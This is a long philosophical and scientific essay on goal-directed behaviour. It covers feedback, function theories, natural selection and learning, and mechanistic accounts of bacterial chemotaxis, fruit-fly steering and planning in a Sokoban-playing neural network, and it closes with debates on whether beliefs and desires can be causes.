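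It is unclear whether all purposeful behaviour involves feedback. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim by what it sees during the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues list the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. These statements are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike counts as feedback. Ernst Mayr thought feedback merely made goal-directed processes more precise. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), he thought the essential element was an evolved program that starts the process and encodes its endpoint.

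The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a further difficulty in 1959. If a goal-directed thing must receive signals from its goal, nobody can search for something that doesn't exist. But Spanish and English explorers spent years looking for El Dorado, a city of gold that didn't exist. A defender could say that they steered by maps and rumours instead, but that explains how they found their way up a river, not why they were looking for a golden city rather than, say, a lake. We seem to need something in the explorers that represented the city, as the stamp collector's model could represent a stamp that somebody had already taken. So feedback can't explain all goal-directed behaviour, though it can still explain the thermostat's.

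### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a definition of goal-directed systems that would cover people, tadpoles and machines. He identified two marks of such systems, which later writers call persistence and plasticity. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, describes persistence as returning to a path after an error, and plasticity as finding the same path from different starting points. Nagel's standard example is human blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. If you drink a lot, your kidneys remove more water, and if you sweat, your muscles release more into the blood.

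A marble in a bowl also has both marks of goal-directed behaviour, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if you push it. Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other, except where the system itself links them. A Watt governor meets this requirement. Its arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam, but if you disconnect it from the engine, any spread of the arms can occur at any engine speed. But Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that smashing the bowl also breaks the link for the marble, because a push to the side then no longer produces a force back towards the middle.

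The 1943 definition excludes the marble because it covers only active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, and the marble rolls back on energy from the push. But a candle burns its own wax, and its flame leans over in a draught and straightens up afterwards without aiming at anything. Unlike the candle, the thermostat has a separate part that varies with the error and switches a supply of energy. This seems to be the important difference, but finding it may require looking inside the object, and Nagel wanted a test based on behaviour alone. Bedau concludes instead that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without referring to value.

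Critics in the dispute over biological agency have added two more cases. Animals die whatever their start in life, and one that escapes a fox will later die of something else. Animals also return to the ground after every jump. Taken literally, Nagel's definition makes death and contact with the ground goals. Requiring a part that corrects errors excludes both. For example, no part of a rabbit detects that the rabbit is still alive and acts to bring about its death.

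Even when there is such a part, it can be hard to tell what the goal is. Okasha argues that the same behaviour fits many candidate goals. The thermostat seems to be keeping the room at about 20 °C, but if you hold a candle near the strip, the heater stays off while the room gets cold, because the thermostat is keeping the strip's temperature steady. The two temperatures normally go together, as the stamps and the register did, so it takes an experiment to separate them. Another experiment would have to separate the strip's temperature from its curvature, and the list of candidate goals has no obvious end.

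*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post, proposes measuring how far a system has a purpose by how much shorter a description of its goal is than a description of its behaviour. For a pocket calculator, the description of the goal is no shorter. The same is true of the thermostat, since "close at 19 and open at 21" is about as short as "keep the room at 20".

### Why the mechanism is there

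The thermostat's strip explains how the room stays warm, but not why the thermostat is there. Someone who wanted a warm room installed it. The human body also regulates its temperature, but nobody installed the mechanism.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula that covers both cases. To say that the function of *X* is *Z* means that

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*, and
2. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

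The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with changing the direction of the debate.

Taken literally, the formula excludes pumping as your heart's function. Your heart formed before it had pumped anything, so its own pumping can't be why it formed. The formula also counts some effects as functions when they aren't. In Christopher Boorse's well-known counterexample, a laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release is a consequence of the leak, but releasing gas isn't the leak's function.

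Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with both problems by appealing to ancestors. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) gives a definition whose main version has two conditions. A thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, partly because of the properties it copied from them, and if it exists because they performed it. Your heart exists because your ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) defends the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection selected it, which philosophers call a selected effect.

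These accounts explain how something can fail at its function. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function because that depends on what earlier hearts did. If we identified goals only by behaviour, a faulty thermostat that kept the room at 30 °C would have 30 °C as its goal and would not count as faulty.

One objection to the selected-effects account is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, before anyone knew of natural selection, so "function" can't mean an effect that was selected for. Millikan replies that she is explaining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word. Chemists likewise discovered that water is H₂O, though people had long talked about water without knowing anything about hydrogen. Neander also defends the selected-effects account, but thinks Millikan gives up too much by rejecting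 the analysis of concepts.

A function in this sense can differ from the goal that an experimenter would find. Wright's example is freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton's goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the function of this movement was to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha says the biology isn't quite right and that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators.

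### Sinkers and drifters

A made-up example shows how such a response could spread. A pond holds 1,000 newborn animals that reproduce without mating. Ten are sinkers, which swim down when the light is strong and up when it is weak. The other 990 are drifters, which ignore the light. Fish hunt by sight near the surface, and 60 per cent of sinkers survive to reproduce, compared with 40 per cent of drifters. Survivors of both kinds have the same number of young, which are the same kind as their parent, and the population returns to 1,000.

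In the first generation 6 sinkers and 396 drifters survive, so sinkers rise from 1 per cent of newborns to about 1.5 per cent. The ratio of sinkers to drifters grows by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, every time. After *t* generations it is

(1/99) × 1.5ᵗ.

| Generation | Sinkers among newborns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If you visited the pond after twenty generations and asked why its animals sink in bright light, the answer would be that sinking had hidden their ancestors from fish. No animal had to know about fish for this to happen. (These are averages. In a real pond, ten sinkers could have a bad year and die out.)

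A chance mutation made the first sinker, and selection only removed drifters. For a trait that arises in one step, this limits what selection can explain. But most mechanisms have several parts, and by spreading one part, selection makes it more likely that the next will arise where it is useful. Suppose a second mutation sharpens the animals' sense of light and helps only sinkers. It is 97 times as likely to occur in a sinker in generation 20 as at the start, because there are 97 times as many sinkers.

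### Whether selection and fitness are circular

In 1866 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace warned Charles Darwin that readers took "natural selection" to imply somebody who selects. He recommended Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", and Darwin adopted it. The new phrase removed the imaginary chooser, but if the fittest animals are by definition the ones that survive, it means only that survivors survive.

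Nothing in the pond chooses which animals survive. The fish eat whatever they can see, and would eat every sinker if they could. The charge that fitness is circular depends on confusing how many offspring an animal actually has with how many it could be expected to have, given its traits and surroundings. In a pond with one sinker and one drifter, suppose the sinker has a 60 per cent chance of surviving and the drifter has a 40 per cent chance. If their fates are independent, there is a 16 per cent chance that only the drifter survives. If fitness meant actual survival, the drifter would then have been the fitter animal. On the usual modern definition, the sinker was fitter but unlucky, because it had the better chance of surviving.

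This helps only if we can find out the expected numbers without waiting to see which kind spreads, and often we can. A biologist could measure how far down the fish can see, work out how long each kind of animal spends in view, and predict which will spread. She could also put the animals in a second pond without fish, where sinkers should lose their advantage. Paul Meehl removed the circularity from accounts of reinforcement in much the same way. Popper once called natural selection almost a tautology, but he took this back in a 1977 lecture.

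It is still close to a tautology that a type with more expected offspring will probably become more common, since this is nearly arithmetic, like the table above. But it could be false that sinkers do better in this pond, that they do so because of the fish, or that their young inherit the habit.

The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* argues that explaining purpose by natural selection is also circular, because all biological activity is already purposive. If only things that strive to survive and reproduce can undergo selection, then selection can't explain where striving came from.

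Selection doesn't presuppose goals, because it needs only things that get copied, with inherited differences that affect how often. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into test tubes with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube after a short time. Molecules that the enzyme could copy faster took over, although no strand of RNA was trying to do anything. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, including the genes it would have needed to infect anything. Because the experiment used an enzyme that organisms had evolved, it leaves open how copying began, but a chemical explanation of that doesn't require the first molecules to have had purposes.

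### Learning as selection within a lifetime

Selection of a sort also happens in a single animal. Suppose a rat in a maze is equally likely to turn left or right, and finds food only on the left. In a simple model, each rewarded turn closes a fifth of the gap between the present probability of turning left and 1. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.68, and after ten rewarded turns it is

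1 − 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.95.

As in the pond, there is variation (the rat sometimes goes left and sometimes right), and one variant becomes more common because of its effects. The rat does not need to predict that food will be on the left, although real rats may.

Unlike what happens in the pond, learning need not copy anything. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports Justin Garson's argument that Millikan's theory can't give functions to new behaviours that an animal learns from their consequences. Garson and David Papineau therefore propose a broader theory, on which something has a function if it lasted while its rivals did not. They restrict the theory to populations, which are roughly groups whose members affect each other's chances of lasting. Without that restriction, it would wrongly give a function to the hardness of pebbles that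 outlast softer ones on a beach.

Millikan says her definition already covers learned behaviour. Its second clause applies to things produced by a device whose function is to do a job by producing them. If the function of a rat's capacity to learn is to get it food by forming useful habits, then a new habit of turning left can derive the function of getting food from that capacity, even though no earlier rat had the habit.

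The rat's training explains why it has the habit, but not how it turns left today. To explain the turn, we would have to trace what happens between its eyes and its legs. Millikan accepts that if an exact double of a person formed by chance, like the duplicate of the stamp collector, its heart would have no function, because it would have no history. A chance double of the trained rat would likewise have the habit without the training. Fulda, who treats an organism's purposiveness as separate from its selected functions, could still say that the rat's double was looking for food. Millikan would say that it only seemed to have a purpose.

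## Three goal-directed behaviours traced to their mechanisms

Researchers have traced three goal-directed behaviours to their mechanisms: a bacterium swimming towards food, a fruit fly walking in a fixed direction, and a neural network playing a puzzle game. In each case they also interfered with the parts of the mechanism to check that those parts produce the behaviour. They have got much further with these three than with a trained rat's left turn, which nobody has yet fully traced.

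### A bacterium that swims towards food

If you dip a fine tube of sugar solution into a dish of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the bacteria soon crowd into the tube. The intentional explanation, that they want food and have noticed where it is, gets some cases wrong. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it, and that ordinary bacteria ignore some chemicals that would feed them.

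*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments, each with a motor at its base. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward, which biologists call a run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured runs and tumbles with a microscope that automatically followed a single cell.

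Lecuit reproduces two of their tracks in *Cellular Motility*. In one, an ordinary cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average of 21.2 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) per second. Tumbles last about 0.1 seconds on average, according to Berg (1988), and the cell then sets off in a more or less random direction. So a typical run in this track lasted about a second and covered about 22 µm, roughly ten times the length of the cell. The other track, from a mutant cell, is a single run of 7.2 seconds at 31.3 µm per second. Mutants of this kind can't swim towards anything, which suggests that the tumbles matter.

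The cell can delay its next tumble, but it can't choose its next direction. Suppose it swims at 20 µm per second, and each tumble is equally likely to point it towards the food or away from it. Runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second. These run lengths are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Here are eight runs, with the cell's position after each one in µm towards the food. The last column gives the positions of a cell that swims in the same directions but whose runs all last 1 second.

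| Run | Direction | Longer runs towards food | Equal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | towards | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | away | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | away | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | towards | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | away | 0 | −20 |
| 6 | towards | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | towards | 60 | 20 |
| 8 | away | 40 | 0 |

The first cell headed away from the food as often as towards it, but it gained 40 µm in 10.8 seconds, counting the tumbles. In general, if the cell's speed is *v*, runs towards and away from the food last *T*₁ and *T*₂, and a tumble lasts *τ*, the average drift is

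*v*(*T*₁ − *T*₂)/(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + 2*τ*),

which here is about 3.7 µm per second. Real cells swim in three dimensions and most of their runs are partly sideways, so the same difference in run length gives a slower drift.

A cell can lengthen the right runs only if something in it registers whether conditions are improving. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that most bacteria are too small to sense a difference in concentration between their two ends and respond only to changes over time. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. When they suddenly mixed swimming cells with an attractant, the concentration rose everywhere at once, and the cells stopped tumbling for a while even though no direction was better than any other.

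In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg worked out the time span over which the cell compares concentrations. Attractant sensed in the last second makes tumbling less likely, while attractant sensed in the three seconds before that makes it more likely. The cell responds to the difference between the two averages. If the concentration rises steadily by 2 units per second, the average over the last second is 1 unit below the present level and the average over the three seconds before that is 5 units below it, so the difference is 4 units. In a uniform liquid the difference is zero at any concentration.

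*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the proteins that do this:

1. Attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface. This makes an attached enzyme, CheA, less active.
2. CheA normally puts phosphate on another protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. With less of this altered CheY about, the motors keep turning counter-clockwise and the run goes on. A further protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so old signals don't build up.
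3. More slowly, the enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. CheB removes them.

Once the methyl groups have offset the attractant's effect, the cell tumbles as often as before. The number of methyl groups lags behind the attractant concentration, so it reflects the concentration a few seconds ago and serves as the cell's memory. Segall and his colleagues tested mutants without working CheR and CheB. These cells still responded to attractant they had met in the last second, but did not compare it with earlier concentrations.

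*Mechanisms of E. coli chemotaxis signaling pathways* calls these pathways the best-understood signalling systems in biology. Researchers are still investigating how the binding of a molecule outside the cell changes CheA at the far end of the receptor. The pathway also doesn't explain why galactose lengthens runs rather than shortening them. Natural selection explains that, since bacteria that swam away from sugar would have left fewer descendants.

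### A fly that keeps to its course

A hungry fruit fly will often walk in one apparently arbitrary direction for hundreds of body lengths, and return to that direction if something knocks it off course. We would naturally say that the fly wants to go that way and notices when it has strayed.

Two teams traced this behaviour through the fly's brain: Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, and Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*. They held flies in place on a ball floating on air, facing a bright bar on a screen. When a fly turned, the bar moved as the sun would appear to, so the fly could use it as a landmark.

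Cells called EPG neurons act as a compass. At any moment a patch of them is active, and the patch's position corresponds to the direction the fly is facing. Mussells Pires and colleagues found a similar patch among the FC2 neurons and suspected that its position corresponds to the direction the fly is trying to go. These two directions are the same while a fly walks straight, so the team separated them by suddenly moving the bar by 90 degrees. In trials where the fly then turned back to its old course, the EPG patch had moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 patch had on average stayed where it was.

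To test whether FC2 activity affects where flies go, and doesn't just correlate with it, the team gave these neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate them in one of two places, about half the structure's width apart. If position stands for direction, the two places should send the fly in nearly opposite directions. The flies took up headings that differed by 166 degrees on average. Flies without the protein did not switch between headings in this way. As the team expected, the heading for a given place differed from fly to fly, because each fly's compass is lined up differently with the bar.

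A third group of cells, the PFL3 neurons, receives both signals. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that the firing rate of one of these cells closely follows

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*₀) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*₀)).

Here *H* is the fly's heading, *G* is its goal direction, and *H*₀ and *G*₀ are the directions that excite this cell most. *d* is the relative strength of the goal signal, and *f* is a curve that gives strong combined inputs a disproportionately large effect. Some PFL3 cells send their output to the right side of the brain and others to the left. The two sets receive the heading signal shifted in opposite directions, by 67.5 degrees in the model that Westeinde and colleagues used.

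A simplified version shows how this produces a turn. Let *f* be squaring, set *d* to 1, and let *E* be the fly's error, which is negative when it faces left of its goal. Averaged over all the cells on each side, the activity is

right: 1 + cos(*E* + 67.5°),
left: 1 + cos(*E* − 67.5°).

| Fly faces | Right cells | Left cells | Right minus left | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° left of goal | 1.92 | 0.08 | 1.85 | right, fast |
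| 30° left of goal | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | right |
| its goal | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | none |
| 30° right of goal | 0.87 | 1.79 | −0.92 | left |
| directly away from goal | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | none |

Without the curve *f*, the cells would only add their inputs. The highs and lows around the circle would then cancel on each side, and the difference between the two sides would be zero whichever way the fly faced.

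In the last row, a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn. But Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly from that position, and traced this to the PFL2 neurons, which are most active when a fly faces away from its goal. When the team activated these cells chemically, flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and slowed down or stepped backwards. In the team's model, PFL2 cells amplify any small difference between right and left, so a fly facing almost directly away from its goal turns fast. This feedback is gentler near the goal, where strong corrections would make the fly overshoot, as they did the torpedo.

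Mussells Pires and colleagues checked the last step by activating PFL3 cells on one side only. Flies turned towards that side in 92 per cent of trials. Activating similar-looking cells called PFL1 had no such effect. The team also blocked the output of roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells and tested whether flies could return to the direction of a wind that had stopped blowing. Out of six wind directions, these flies managed about one fewer than normal flies. This small loss is about what the model predicts when only some of the cells stop working.

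Flies also ignore some displacements that they would correct at other times. An intentional explanation is that the fly doesn't always care where it is going. Westeinde and colleagues explain the variation with a single number in their model that scales the inputs to the PFL2 and PFL3 cells. In their recordings, the voltage of these cells changed more when flies corrected a displacement than when they ignored it, and the change came before the turn.

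The circuit explains how a fly keeps to a direction, but not how it chose that direction. Where the goal is stored is also unknown. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 patch drift while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, so the memory may lie elsewhere, for instance in the strengths of connections between neurons. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* offers a similar hypothesis for flies that return to a plume of scent. Steering signals from smell and temperature also compete for control of the legs. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, they reach DNa02, a neuron that also carries the output of PFL3 cells towards the body.

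### A network that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Some neural networks play Sokoban well, and people who watch them tend to say that a network takes a box the long way round because it has seen that the short way is blocked.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether anything inside such a network corresponds to a plan. The network had learned only by trial and error from reward, with no built-in model of the game or routine for searching through moves. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

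The team looked for plans with a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each of a square's 32 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It does this once for each of five answers: the next box to leave this square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it. A second kind of probe did the same for the player's steps. Both predicted what the network would do later in the level much better than probes given only the board. When the team made the network wait for five steps before moving, the predictions improved, as expected if the network was planning while it waited.

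A prediction doesn't show that the network uses these numbers. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the player's walk and 200 for a box. Left alone, the network took the short route. The team then added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for one direction to a square at the start of the long route. This table gives the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long route, with random weights of similar size for comparison:

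| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random changes also worked fairly often, at widely varying rates, so the 56 per cent success rate in the first layer isn't very impressive. The result for boxes in the third layer is much stronger. The team had also changed only one square of the long route, and the network planned the rest itself.

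Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design and found that they could read the plan without a probe. For example, one of the 32 numbers might be high on every square from which a box will later move right, and another on every square from which a box will later move down. Across the three layers, they classed 59 of the 96 numbers as carrying the plan. When they stopped these 59 from carrying anything over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. A random 37 of the 59 still produced a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't only due to the first group being larger.

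They also worked out how the network builds a plan. It starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets, then extends each piece one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the pieces meet. Squares with walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route that has hit a dead end and erase it. To test this, the team forced the numbers at a wall to be positive. The dead-end route was no longer erased, and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

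If two routes start from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the more active one remains. When the team cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. Knowing these mechanisms also helped the team repair a failure. The network could solve one type of zigzag level only up to 15 squares across, because its activity faded along longer routes. When the team made the connections that extend and maintain routes a fifth stronger, the network could solve levels up to 25 squares across.

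The network usually takes the shorter route, and its training favoured this by deducting 0.1 points for every step. But Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the route numbers that measures length. The network takes shorter routes because they join up sooner. If a route grows by one square from each end every round, 7 squares take four rounds to fill and 13 take seven. The team tested this by giving the network two nearly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, with two squares missing from each. It took the longer one. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it took the shorter one.

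The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, leaves to push another and then returns to the first, and the team can't say what makes it switch. Moving the player by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more separately trained networks, but all had the same design and played the same game.

### Goals, options and counters

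| | Bacterium | Fly | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented goal | none | a direction | target squares and routes to them |
| What it compares | concentration now and earlier | heading and goal | routes |
| Nearest thing to a counter | CheY with phosphate | PFL2 activity | strength of activity along a route |

Nothing in the bacterium represents food or a place where food might be. The methyl groups record the recent past, and the cell would swim the same way if there were no food to reach. The fly does represent a goal. The FC2 patch stays in place while the fly faces elsewhere, and moving the patch changes where the fly goes. So biologists have evidence of the goal other than the direction the fly ends up taking, as critics of biological agency demanded. In the network, some numbers mark the targets and others mark planned routes. Researchers haven't found anything that represents the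 general aim of getting boxes onto targets. The network pursues that aim because its connections start routes at boxes and targets and join them.

Of the three, only the network compares options. The bacterium tries one direction at a time and detects only afterwards whether it was a good one. The fly's circuit subtracts left from right, which looks like choosing the larger of two numbers, but neither number is a prediction of what a turn would achieve. Before moving, the network develops two routes and drops one, so it is the closest of the three to the stamp collector. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. They liken the strength of activity along a route to an estimate of how good the route is. This is reasonable for dead ends, where the activity turns negative, but less convincing when both routes lead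 to the target, because the network then takes whichever connects with the stronger activity, even if it is nearly twice as long.

The bacterium's closest thing to a counter is its level of phosphorylated CheY, which combines the signals from all the receptors. This level falls when conditions improve, so a cell that used it as a measure of success would have to minimise it. But CheR and CheB return it to its usual value, so after a while it is much the same in rich surroundings as in poor ones. Mutants with no CheY keep the level at zero, the lowest possible, yet they swim without tumbling and fail to find food.

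PFL2 activity is a better candidate for something the fly turns in order to lower, since it is lowest when the fly faces its goal and highest when it faces the opposite way. But PFL2 activity affects how fast the fly turns, the PFL3 cells determine which way, and no known part of the circuit computes which turn would lower PFL2 activity.

Besides choosing moves, the network estimates the reward still to come. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the squares on its planned routes, which would make sense because each remaining step loses points. The estimate was there to help with training, and the network doesn't use it to choose moves, so removing that output from the trained network wouldn't change how it plays.

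## Whether an explanation of choice must avoid beliefs and desires

Biologists can trace a fly's turn to the neurons that hold its goal, but nobody can yet do the same for a woman's decision to take an umbrella to work. We can still explain her decision by saying that she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Defenders of such explanations think this one is adequate, and that Soares's demand to explain choice by parts that don't choose would reject it for no good reason.

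### One umbrella and three possible reasons

The explanation would be circular if the only evidence for her belief and desire were that she took the umbrella. That act fits many combinations of belief and desire. She might have expected strong sun and wanted shade, or promised to return the umbrella to a friend. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) makes the general point that we can't infer someone's preferences from their choices without knowing their beliefs, or their beliefs without knowing what they value.

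But the three explanations make different predictions about what she would do if something changed:

| Change | Wants to stay dry | Wants shade | Wants to return it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that it will be dry and sunny | leaves it | takes it | takes it |
| Her friend cancels | takes it | takes it | leaves it |

Someone could also ask her what she believes and wants, or find out which forecast she read. The trivial utility function, which assigns 1 to whatever happened, can't be checked in any comparable way. So there is evidence for her belief and desire besides the choice they explain, and neither of them is a choice.

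### Reasons as causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that explanations like this one are causal. Suppose the woman expects rain and wants to stay dry, but takes the umbrella only because her friend needs it back. She has a reason that would justify taking it, but she doesn't take it for that reason. The only good explanation Davidson could find for the difference was that one reason caused her to act and the other didn't. *Active Inference* (2026), which is about measuring agency in AI systems, includes a similar requirement in its definition of agency, on the grounds that an action is explainable only if mental states cause it.

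Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. Hume had taught that a cause must be distinct from its effect, but wanting to stay dry seems to consist partly in a tendency to do things like take an umbrella. If so, saying that the desire caused the act sounds like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. A. I. Melden made an objection of this kind in 1961.

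Davidson replied that links in meaning hold between descriptions, whereas causation holds between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of what it means, but the cause may have been a dropped match, which is a different event from the fire. In any case, the link between wanting to stay dry and taking an umbrella is loose, since a woman who wants to stay dry may call a taxi or forget her umbrella.

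Davidson later found a problem with his own account. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he didn't let go for a reason. For someone to act for a reason, then, the belief and desire have to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. The difference between the climber's slip and a decision seems to lie in the steps between the thought and the hand's movement, which is a problem for the view that philosophers can ignore mechanisms.

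A reason also doesn't have to explain everything about an act. In an example from *Beyond ‘Rationalism’* (Bridges, 2023), a woman says she drove downtown to get a haircut. When asked why she didn't take the train, she mentions the reduced timetable, and when asked about that, she blames the mayor's handling of the budget. Bridges argues that none of these answers is "the complete explanation" until we know what the person asking failed to understand. He also denies that a reason must show why someone did one thing rather than another. If two equally good umbrellas hang by the door, wanting to stay dry explains why the woman took the one she did, but not why she left the other.

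### A pattern that a physicist could miss

Dennett defends beliefs and desires without relying on inner causes. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do what makes sense given both. On the physical stance, you instead predict from its physical state and the laws of physics.

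In a 1981 essay, Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do by calculating how our particles will move. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares, they can predict how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they miss something real if they don't see that countless other movements, even by other people, could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Predicting each movement correctly would not give them the generalisation that people who expect a price to rise tend to buy.

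In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett counted a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, even if that description gets a few details wrong. "She takes an umbrella when she expects rain" summarizes years of her mornings, though it is wrong about the one when she forgot.

This claim is weaker than Davidson's, since behaviour can follow a pattern whether or not each belief corresponds to a separate event in the brain. That makes it easier to defend, but leaves it less clear how the belief explains the act. A chess computer may reliably play as if it wanted to get its queen out early, although no part of the program represents that aim. We can predict its play from the aim, but the aim is not one of the causes of its moves.

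### Changing the belief and changing the act

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory gives a test for whether a belief is a cause. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without interfering with other influences, would change the second. In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies used a related idea to argue that a mental state can be a better candidate for the cause of an act than the brain state that realises it.

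They discuss a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and now pecks at a scarlet target. Scarlet was enough to make it peck, but if the target hadn't been scarlet, it might well have been crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked. The pigeon wouldn't have pecked if the target hadn't been red, so the redness made the difference.

Suppose that several patterns of neural firing could each realise the woman's belief that it would rain, and that this morning it was pattern 17. If it hadn't been pattern 17, it might have been pattern 18, and she would still have taken the umbrella, but if she hadn't expected rain, she would have left it. The belief is therefore the right cause to cite, even though pattern 17 was enough to produce the act. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, generalises this to the claim that behaviour is mainly the product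 of what is meaningful to a system, rather than of the biochemical details that realise the meaning at a given moment.

But the argument depends on which effect we want to explain. If the stamp collector's circuit had subtracted the other way round, the robot would still have ended up with five stamps, but it would have taken the envelope. If the same program had scored bottle caps, the robot would have stayed put with two stamps. So the robot's goal made the difference to how many stamps it got, while the direction of the subtraction made the difference between the trade and the envelope. List and Menzies accept this kind of result. They think the higher-level state is the difference-maker only when the effect would still occur if the state were realised slightly differently, and researchers have to find out case by case whether it would.

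### Whether the two explanations compete

All these arguments assume that the woman is the sort of thing that acts on beliefs and desires. Writing "it will rain" and "stay dry" on a stone won't make it pick up an umbrella. Something about the woman lets a belief and a desire combine to move her arm, and citing the belief and the desire doesn't explain what that is. The interventionist argument shows that changing her belief would change what she does, but it doesn't explain how anything could be arranged so that this is true.

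Soares was asking about that arrangement. The umbrella explanation answers a different question, much as "the guest had opium in his wine" does not answer "how does opium cause sleep?" So far the two do not conflict, and the naive philosophers' mistake was not using the word "wants".

There might be a conflict if beliefs and desires could not be explained by physical parts at all. Davidson's later work is the natural place to look for one, because in 1970 he argued that no strict laws connect mind and body. He combined three claims:

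1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
2. Wherever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law, meaning one without exceptions.
3. No strict law connects events described in mental terms with events described in physical terms.

If the woman's belief causes her arm to move, a strict law must cover the two events. By the third claim, that law can't mention beliefs, so the belief must also have a physical description. Davidson concluded that every mental event that interacts with the physical world is itself a physical event. He held the third claim because we attribute beliefs and desires, unlike anything in physics, by making sense of a person as a whole. One surprising remark can lead us to revise what we thought she believed last week.

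If Davidson is right, nobody will ever write an exceptionless dictionary that translates "believes it will rain" into a type of brain state. But Soares doesn't need one. The same patch of FC2 activity stood for a different heading in each fly, but biologists still explained how a fly steers by its goal. They needed to know how the goal and heading signals combine within a fly, and an explanation like that can tolerate exceptions. (Davidson would not have credited a fly with beliefs, so this doesn't refute him.)

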